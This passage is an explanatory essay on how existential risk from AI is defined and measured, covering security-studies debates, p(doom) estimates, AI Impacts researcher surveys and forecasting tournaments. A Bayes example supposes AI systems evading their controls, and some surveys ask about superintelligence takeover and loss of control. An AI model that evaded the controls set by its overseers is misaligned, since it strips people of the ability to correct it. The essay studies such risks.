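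In a made-up example, nine rival states each face a 5% chance of conquest. Any of them can build a weapon that cuts its own chance of conquest to 2%, but each weapon built adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that kills everyone. The table adds these small probabilities together.

| Who builds the weapon | Danger to a state that builds it | Danger to a state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
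| Nobody | – | 5% |
| One state | 2% + 1% = 3% | 5% + 1% = 6% |
| Eight states | 2% + 8% = 10% | 5% + 8% = 13% |
| All nine | 2% + 9% = 11% | – |

A state is safer if it builds, whatever the others do. If only one state builds, its danger falls from 5% to 3%, and if eight have already built, the ninth cuts its danger from 13% to 11% by building too. Yet when all nine build, each is more than twice as likely to be destroyed as when none had. Advisers who thought only about their own state's survival would always recommend building.

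The AI scientist Stuart Russell sees a similar trap among AI companies. In the conversation Gilman recounts, Russell said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both stated they would stop if everyone else agreed to, but nobody had agreed.

Sears made this part of a larger theory in another paper, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*. According to the theory, the means of destruction available at a given time determine which political arrangements can keep people safe. Castle walls protected a town until attackers had good cannon. Sears argued that nation-states, military force and the balance of power likewise can no longer protect people from the weapons and technologies that now exist, and that "security" should therefore mean the survival of humanity.

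### The critique by Hobson and Corry

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry examined Sears's proposal in 2023, in a journal section devoted to his legacy. They begin with its referent object, "humanity". People who have claimed to speak for humanity or civilisation have often excluded some humans as "savages", although the word seems to include everyone. Even a definition that leaves nobody out can hide large differences. For example, a subsistence farmer and the head of an AI company both belong to humanity, but only the company head is helping to create the danger from AI.

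Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. "Risk" came from insurance, where analysts could break a danger into parts. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives a formula of this kind:

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*,

where *H* is the probability of the hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable that is. With a 10% chance of a disaster, 8 billion people exposed and no survivors, the risk is 0.10 × 8 billion × 1, or 800 million expected deaths. That equals the toll of a pandemic that is certain to kill one person in ten. The two differ greatly if *E* also includes everyone who might live later, as Benthall suggests it could.

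Hobson and Corry use "threat" to mean something more direct than a risk. A threat looms, and one can see how it would cause harm. A risk may be distant and uncertain, and may be only a set of conditions that make some future harm possible. If governments apply emergency measures to risks as well as threats, those measures have no obvious limit, because almost any research or technology might contribute to a disaster one day. Hobson and Corry cite Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which protection against dangerous inventions leads to global surveillance and policing before any crime has happened.

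Hobson and Corry's last objection is to Sears's assumption that the logic of security is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". Securitisation theory was a model of how states had talked about security since about 1940, when ministries of war began to give way to institutions of national security. Secrecy, enemies and exceptional powers are part of that history. Declaring an emergency on behalf of humanity also requires someone to decide what humanity's interests are and what to do about them. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states would make those decisions and present their own interests as everyone's.

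Journalists have raised the same worry about AI. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. In the worst case, measures meant to protect humanity could produce a lasting tyranny. Sears's definition does not cover such a tyranny, so a government that relied on that definition alone could overlook the danger.

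Even Hobson and Corry credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to relate security to existential risk, and with making explicit what others in the field had left vague. He also warned that national-security thinking could increase the danger, so he was not proposing to extend it unchanged to the whole planet. The history of abuses in humanity's name is a stronger reason to limit what governments may do in an emergency than to avoid humanity as a referent object, since abuses have been committed in the name of national security too. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would also kill people in countries without nuclear weapons, and a framework that counts only the nuclear states gives those people no say. But Sears's definition doesn't settle who may act for humanity, which a working policy would have to do.

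### Gunitsky's objection to p(doom)

Gunitsky published his post on September 17, 2026, nine days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He described the figures that followed as a "bidding war over the doomsday odds" and argued that they confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk, in this sense, means that the chances are known. In a lottery where players choose six numbers from 49, for example, a ticket has exactly a one in 13,983,816 chance of winning. Uncertainty means that nobody can work out the chances, because there are no earlier cases to work from. Gunitsky treats existential threats as uncertain and thinks that giving them percentages creates an illusion of precision.

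(This is a narrower sense of "risk" than Bostrom's or Benthall's. By Gunitsky's usage, an "existential risk" from AI isn't strictly a risk at all.)

Other critics have made similar complaints. According to the Romanian summary in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Wired that people often discuss extinction risk without quantifiable evidence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the assumptions and supposed pathways to disaster behind figures that only seem precise.

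Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have a reply, and Gunitsky grants much of it. He accepts that people can put a number on AI doom so long as everyone understands that it expresses subjective confidence. Bayesians would add that such numbers can respond to evidence even when there are no past cases to count. They use Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

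The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Someone who gives AI doom a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. Suppose AI systems then evade their controls in a way that is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

A sceptic who started at 0.1% and judged the evidence in the same way would move only to about 0.3%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 80. The Bayesian reply therefore defends the use of numbers but doesn't show that any particular number is accurate, and the strength of the evidence is also a matter of judgement. Gunitsky is right that "10%" sounds more exact than it is. But a legislator voting on a pause still has to judge whether the danger is large enough to justify one, and refusing to give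 a number doesn't make that judgement more accurate.

Gunitsky's list of p(doom) figures, like others, also mixes different outcomes and time horizons, so its entries would not be comparable even with perfect knowledge of the chances. For instance, New Humanist attributes an estimate to Geoffrey Hinton of a 10% chance within 30 years if governments don't regulate AI strongly, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and has no such condition.

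Farrell thinks the international order may be changing so fast that scholars can't usefully test predictions about it against each other. They could instead develop several incompatible accounts of what might happen, check only that none is obviously wrong or self-contradictory, and help governments prepare for many of them. He is writing about world politics in general, but the approach would suit someone who takes AI catastrophe seriously and distrusts every estimate of its probability.

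Gunitsky also wrote that he had seen "almost nobody in my field" ask what a threat to the whole species does to the structure of global politics. E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (2022) had earlier found the two research communities "fundamentally disjointed". But the political scientist Ian Bremmer had discussed the AI warnings a day before Gunitsky, in a column titled *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*. Dahlia Simangan had also written about anxieties over human extinction in *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?* (2023), though as part of a debate about humanity's effects on the planet rather than AI. Gunitsky's remark fairly describes how little the field has written on AI, but political scientists have not ignored extinction.

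### Extinction and "catastrophic" outcomes

In a November 2026 interview with Wired, Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who also works on AI, separated extinction from "catastrophic" outcomes. The same month, he questioned Coxon at an event held by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports. The institute's profile, *Rob Reich*, lists early books on democracy and education.

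People who make this distinction can take AI disasters seriously while doubting that AI will kill everyone. In Gilman's account, an unnamed chief executive told Russell that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that this was the best case because the alternative was something bigger and irreversible. Russell suggested that an AI Chernobyl might be a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid, or an engineered pathogen. The original Chernobyl and COVID were both catastrophes, but humanity survived them with its future intact. Russell estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost a trillion dollars, and that COVID killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion dollars.

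Two people in the same conversation can use the term in these two different senses. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked about the "existential risk" that AI might end humanity "or simply be responsible for large-scale disasters". Kaplan, an AI expert and entrepreneur, answered that existential risk "means wiping out humanity", and compared the danger from AI to an alien landing. His answer was about extinction, so a listener couldn't infer from it that he thought large-scale disasters were equally unlikely.

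### Two divided fields

Kaplan and Mounk don't represent their fields, because neither field has a single view. Political scientists disagree about whether to study grand theories or statistics, about what drives states, and about AI. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026), Nicholas Grossman, who teaches international relations, accepts that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but doesn't find a "digital demon that kills us all" among them.

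AI researchers are just as divided. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* agrees with much of the AI safety movement that governments spend far too little on protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, but rejects its arguments about existential risk from AI. Some scholars belong to both camps, such as Hobson, who works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and writes about theories of security.

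The table gives the most common usage in each field, with the main exceptions. In discussions of AI, the outcomes called existential are usually permanent by nature. Everyone's death is permanent, and Paul Christiano, whom Chivers quotes, warned of an "irreversible loss of control". There is less agreement on how bad an outcome must be to count, and Benthall asks what Samuel Marks's "similarly bad outcomes" could be.

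| | AI research on existential risk | Political science on existential threats |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humanity | Usually a state, regime or people; humanity for the nuclear realists and Sears |
| Threshold | Extinction, or disempowerment of nearly everyone; sometimes just "doom" | The referent object's failure to survive; for Sears, at least the collapse of civilisation |
| Permanence | Usually required | Not required, since a state or civilisation can recover |
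| Probability | Often a percentage that expresses a degree of belief | Seldom a number; securitisation scholars need not judge how likely the threat is |
| Purpose | To estimate the danger and reduce it | To explain how states behave and how claims of danger win acceptance; for Sears, also to guide policy |

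## How surveys of AI researchers word the question

Unlike the insiders who spoke out in September 2026, survey respondents have to use someone else's wording. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. Newspapers have reported its results as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, although none of its probability questions is about extinction alone.

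### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

In AI Impacts' original question about catastrophe, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

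In 2016, 352 researchers took part, 21% of those AI Impacts had contacted. Their median answers, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), were 20% for an extremely good effect, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (The medians add up to 80% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.)

Extinction is only an example of an extremely bad effect, so respondents had to decide what else was bad enough. The phrase "in the long run" helps a little. Someone might call the long-run effect of the pandemic in "One in ten" neutral because civilisation recovers, but lasting tyranny would be easier to call extremely bad. The 5% figure also has no time horizon and is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing.

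The second round, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, ran from June 12 to August 3, 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded (738 people), and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad effect was again 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar question.

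By the third round, in autumn 2023, ChatGPT was famous and many scientists had signed public warnings about AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited authors from six leading conferences and journals instead of two. They received 2,778 responses, 15% of those they contacted. The median probability given to an extremely bad effect stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

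### "Or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

In 2022, AI Impacts also began asking some respondents more directly about extinction. By 2023 there were three versions of the question, and each respondent received one of them at random:

- The general question asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
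- The control question has the same outcome but gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question is the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

None of the three tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
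|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad effect | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | Not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The apparent trend in AI researchers' views between 2022 and 2023 depends on the question. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad effect fell sharply, but their answers to the general question hardly changed. The general question had only 149 answers in 2022, too few to rule out a small shift.

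Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close, and suggest that most of the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad effect may have been for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rather than lesser disasters. The means fit this less well. In 2023, the mean was 9% for an extremely bad effect and 16.2% for the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment. If both of those outcomes are extremely bad, the mean for an extremely bad effect should be at least as high as the mean for the general question. The question about extremely bad effects also assumes very capable machines, which should, if anything, raise its mean further.

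One possible reason is that people who divide 100% among five outcomes have to think about the four that aren't extremely bad, whereas people who answer the general question are asked only about a disaster. Another is that some researchers don't think permanent disempowerment is extremely bad. Someone who expected a future like Comfortable dependence could include it in their answer to the general question and also call it good on balance. The averages are compatible with either explanation.

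Respondents have to decide for themselves what "similarly" means. Everyone's death is permanent and severe, but disempowerment counts only if it is comparable, and people who expect exactly the same events can disagree about whether it is. "Severe" could refer to how much power people lose or to how badly they live afterwards, so respondents could disagree about Comfortable dependence, in which people lose all their power but live well.

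Suppose a researcher gives AI a 2% chance of causing extinction, a 4% chance of making a lasting tyranny possible, and a 10% chance of leading to Comfortable dependence, with no overlap between the three. The researcher's answer to the general question could be any of these:

- 2%, if neither of the other futures is as severe as extinction;
- 6%, if only the tyranny is;
- 12%, if the dependence is, but the tyranny doesn't disempower "the human species" because its rulers are human;
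- 16%, if both count.

The highest answer is eight times the lowest, though the researcher's expectations about the future are the same in all four.

Grace explained the wording in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The project was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. Grace concedes that nobody can therefore tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and thinks it may be a small part. Some respondents wrote comments about other risks, and in Grace's experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than extinction. Grace also warns that shortening the outcome to "extinction" can mislead people about causes, because the word may make them think of different dangers from those that would permanently disempower humanity.

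Journalists still shortened the question's wording. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

The median answer to the control question was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5% for the general question. This is odd because the general question covers every catastrophe that comes from failing to control AI, as well as others, such as extinction caused by terrorists who used an obedient AI to design a virus. The probability for the control question should therefore be the same or lower.

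No individual researcher was inconsistent, since nobody answered both questions. The two groups could have differed by luck, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2023, the means differed by 3.2 percentage points. The standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers were spread, were 23 and 26 points, so the standard error of the difference is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

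The gap is about 2.7 times that. If the two questions had the same average answer among all such researchers, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a hundred surveys. The means differed in the same direction in 2022.

The medians make the effect look bigger than it is. People like round numbers, so many answers fall on exactly 5% or 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 51.4% of the 661 people who answered the control question gave at least 10%. If ten of that majority had answered below 10% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

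Psychologists call a similar mistake the conjunction fallacy. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description easier to picture but cannot make it more probable. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have the same effect by giving respondents a story about how the catastrophe happens.

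Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only what would follow. Someone who read the question this way, and who saw a 40% chance of losing control and a 25% chance of catastrophe if that happened, would answer 25%, when the correct answer for this route is 10%. AI Impacts could test this by asking for the two probabilities separately.

The anomaly also weakens an argument that Grace uses to combine the three questions. A 5% risk within a century implies at least a 5% risk over all time, and a 5% risk from loss of control implies at least a 5% risk from AI in general. AI Impacts therefore concludes that if all the medians are 5% or more, the whole group must put the general risk at 5% or more. The logic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if respondents would reason the same way, and the higher answers to the control question suggest that they might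 not. The argument wasn't needed in 2023, because the general question alone had a median of 5%.

Answers to the 100-year question were closer to what one would expect. Their mean was 14.4%, 1.8 points below the mean for the general question. Researchers may think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they may pay little attention to the deadline. The gap is small enough that it could also be chance.

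Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Some researchers estimated the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of mastering every task, and the result was 17 years. Others estimated the probability for fixed dates, and Grace and colleagues calculated from their answers an equivalent of 34 years.

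### The fourth round

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, under the title AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. (The project's website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round on the same page had 2,778 respondents.)

A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the response counts and results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. For the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean answer from 1,489 researchers was 18.2%; 51% of them answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,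 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% for the same 1,489 researchers.

The median for the general question therefore doubled in a little over a year, but its mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Combining the three versions from 2023 in the same way gives a mean of about 16.6%, so that measure also rose by less than two points. Researchers probably did become more concerned, but it would be misleading to say that their concern doubled. Some of the change could also come from who answered, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

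AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced AI (the colleagues of people like Hubinger and Coxon), because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample was drawn from. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the resignations and warnings of September 2026, or to anything else in AI after 2024.

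The probabilities also don't show what researchers want done. In the same round, 34% said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and an equal share said slower progress would. Some researchers who gave high probabilities may have wanted AI to go faster, perhaps because they also gave high probabilities to very good outcomes. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremes.

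### Dietterich's objection and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that make respondents assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher expects. He said people could use almost any answer to such a question to support alarming conclusions.

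This objection is fair against anyone who quotes the 5% for an extremely bad effect without stating the assumption. It doesn't apply to the general question, which doesn't include that assumption and for which the mean answer was higher. "Almost any answer" is also an overstatement, since it would have been hard to raise an alarm with a median of zero.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked people to speculate about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret, but the control question suggests that it wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates.

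Other critics worried that researchers who see AI as a major threat to humanity might be more likely to take part, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that shares that concern. Grace makes several points in reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly about the 2023 round.

About 95% of people who answered any of the survey reached the end. Even if everyone who left was less worried than everyone who stayed, and the least worried 5% of those who stayed skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still a 5% chance of extinction.

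Of those invited, 85% never started the survey. If they were all less worried than those who took part, the true median could be close to zero. AI Impacts tried to make this unlikely by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying respondents $50 each. Around 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. These people could see at most three pages before they had to answer, and extinction came up only on the third.

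Grace's best evidence comes from the researchers who had thought least about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about this subject. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most discussed it a few times, so concern about AI catastrophe is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

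This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the 5%. It doesn't answer another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents probably hadn't done a careful risk analysis and that nobody asked them to justify their predictions. A researcher who can't remember thinking about the subject presumably hasn't analysed it. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough guesses and that AI experts aren't known to be good forecasters. Grace still thinks the survey is useful, because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and because governments rely on some guess about AI whatever they decide.

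Some respondents might write "5%" when they think the probability is far lower. In a study by Karger and colleagues, people gave vastly lower extinction probabilities after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%.

Uneven response rates may have skewed the results in both directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the invitation list left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors might have had other dangers in mind.

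### Surveys without a probability of catastrophe

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and chose not to ask how likely a catastrophe was. In answer to an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, because someone may think there is a 10% chance of losing humanity's future eventually and still worry most about fake videos in the next election.

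AI Impacts' own respondents answered similarly. In the fourth round of its survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

An open question doesn't prompt respondents to mention extinction, but their silence about it is hard to interpret. Someone who names misinformation might give extinction a probability of 0% or 30%. AI Impacts also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues' methods. Their survey had a response rate of 4%, they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys, and they don't appear to have reported any attempt to measure whether non-respondents held different views. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but such a low response rate leaves plenty of room for bias.

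Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with various claims, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Like polls of public concern, this result doesn't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. "Catastrophic" could also cover much less than the end of humanity. Field was mainly trying to explain why experts disagree, and found that those least worried about catastrophe also tended to be the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people seek them out.

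Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021) surveyed specialists in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, a war made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse. They disagreed widely about which was most likely, which shows that people who fear existential catastrophe may be picturing quite different events. The answers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who put the overall risk at 1% could give the same answers as someone who put it at 90%.

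### Different respondents and small changes of wording

In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%.

The safety leaders' figure was two and a half times the 10% median from researchers in AI Impacts' fourth round, but the two surveys differed in wording and date, so the ratio doesn't show how much more worried the safety leaders were. They probably are more worried, since many of them have made a career of reducing the risk. Their question was broader in that it didn't require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction, so a respondent could include Comfortable dependence without deciding how bad it was. It was also narrower, because it had a deadline and AI Impacts' general question had none.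 The safety leaders answered 14 months later, after a period of fast progress.

The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted AI Impacts' general question for their audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The median was in the 40% to 60% range. People who choose to attend an event about AI and existential risk are likely to be more worried than most. The organisers also added a note about AI advances being "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine a world without regulation and made their answers closer to conditional probabilities. Respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so 41% and 59% counted as the same answer.

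The most recent figures come from Cybernews, which surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, just after the wave of warnings. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's French report *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That share is close to the 51% in AI Impacts' fourth round, but a "catastrophe" could be a cyberattack that kills thousands. Of the Cybernews respondents, 37.9% saw malicious use of AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years.

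| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general question, December 2024 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people at a meeting on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
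| Harvard event | Members of the audience | As in AI Impacts' general question, with AI advances "unimpeded" | None | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | More than 4,000 AI researchers | Main concern, in the respondent's own words | None | 3% named existential risk |
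| Field | 111 AI experts | Whether catastrophic risks should concern researchers | None | 78% agreed |
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 researchers in AI safety and governance | Which scenario caused an existential catastrophe | Catastrophe already assumed | Wide disagreement |

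## Forecasting studies that define the outcome in numbers

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had to decide for themselves which kinds of disempowerment were as severe as extinction. Forecasting researchers try to leave no such decision to respondents. They want an outcome defined so that someone with no stake in the answer could tell, on a given date, whether it had happened.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that expert predictions tend to be vague. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of an expert saying that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis. Nobody can prove this expert wrong, because the prediction doesn't specify a date or define "crisis". Tetlock therefore tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Someone who has made hundreds of such forecasts has a record that others can check.

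The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how a strict rule can prevent disputes but exclude relevant events. The Institute asked forecasters when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its order against Anthropic's Fable 5. The order didn't count under the Institute's rule because Anthropic had already released the model. With a looser question, people could have argued at length about whether it counted. But the strict question missed an event that was highly relevant to anyone who wanted to know whether governments would step in.

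Waiting to see what happens is not a very useful way to check a forecast of human extinction, so researchers have tried lower thresholds, nearer deadlines, and rewards that don't depend on the outcome.

### A tenth of humanity, or all but 5,000

The Forecasting Research Institute applied these methods to human extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with Tetlock among the organisers. The Institute counts 89 of the 169 participants as superforecasters and 80 as experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics and mostly over periods of up to two years. The experts worked on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general.

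Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for the most useful explanations. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also guessed what the others would forecast and earned more for guessing well.

An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median forecasts:

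| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament's definition of "extinction" is slightly broader than the ordinary one, since humanity would count as extinct even if 4,000 people survived in a bunker. Hadshar describes Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as strictly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction. That is nearly right, but if the descendants of those 4,000 people rebuilt everything, the event would count as an extinction under the tournament's definition and not as an existential catastrophe under Ord's.

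The AI experts' median probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their median for catastrophe. For superforecasters, the fraction is just over a sixth for 2100 and a hundredth for 2030. The choice of outcome can also change which danger looks worse. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

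The two groups shared a definition but still disagreed. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

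Some of the gap may reflect different views about when very capable AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) existed by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and for extinction by 2200 it was 3%. AI experts went from 2% to 6% for 2100, and gave 7% for 2200. The assumption narrowed the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, and the later date narrowed it to a little over two. (These questions referred only to "human extinction", without the 5,000 figure, so part of each change could come from the wording.)

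### A collapse that lasts a million years

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

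The study, which came out in 2024, counted any of three outcomes as an existential catastrophe:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the second and third "unrecoverable collapse". World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economy would have to shrink by about 99% and never grow back. The definition sets Bostrom's "permanent" at a million years. This is exact but impossible to check in practice, since confirming the outcome might take until about the year 1,002,100. The definition is still useful because it ensures that all 22 participants estimate the same thing.

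They gave very different answers. The concerned group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% at the start and 20% at the end, while the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about other outcomes:

| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 |
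| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population, or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the groups as closer on the second outcome than on the first. Their estimates are closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points, with a gap of about 31 compared with 20. By either measure, the disagreement wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

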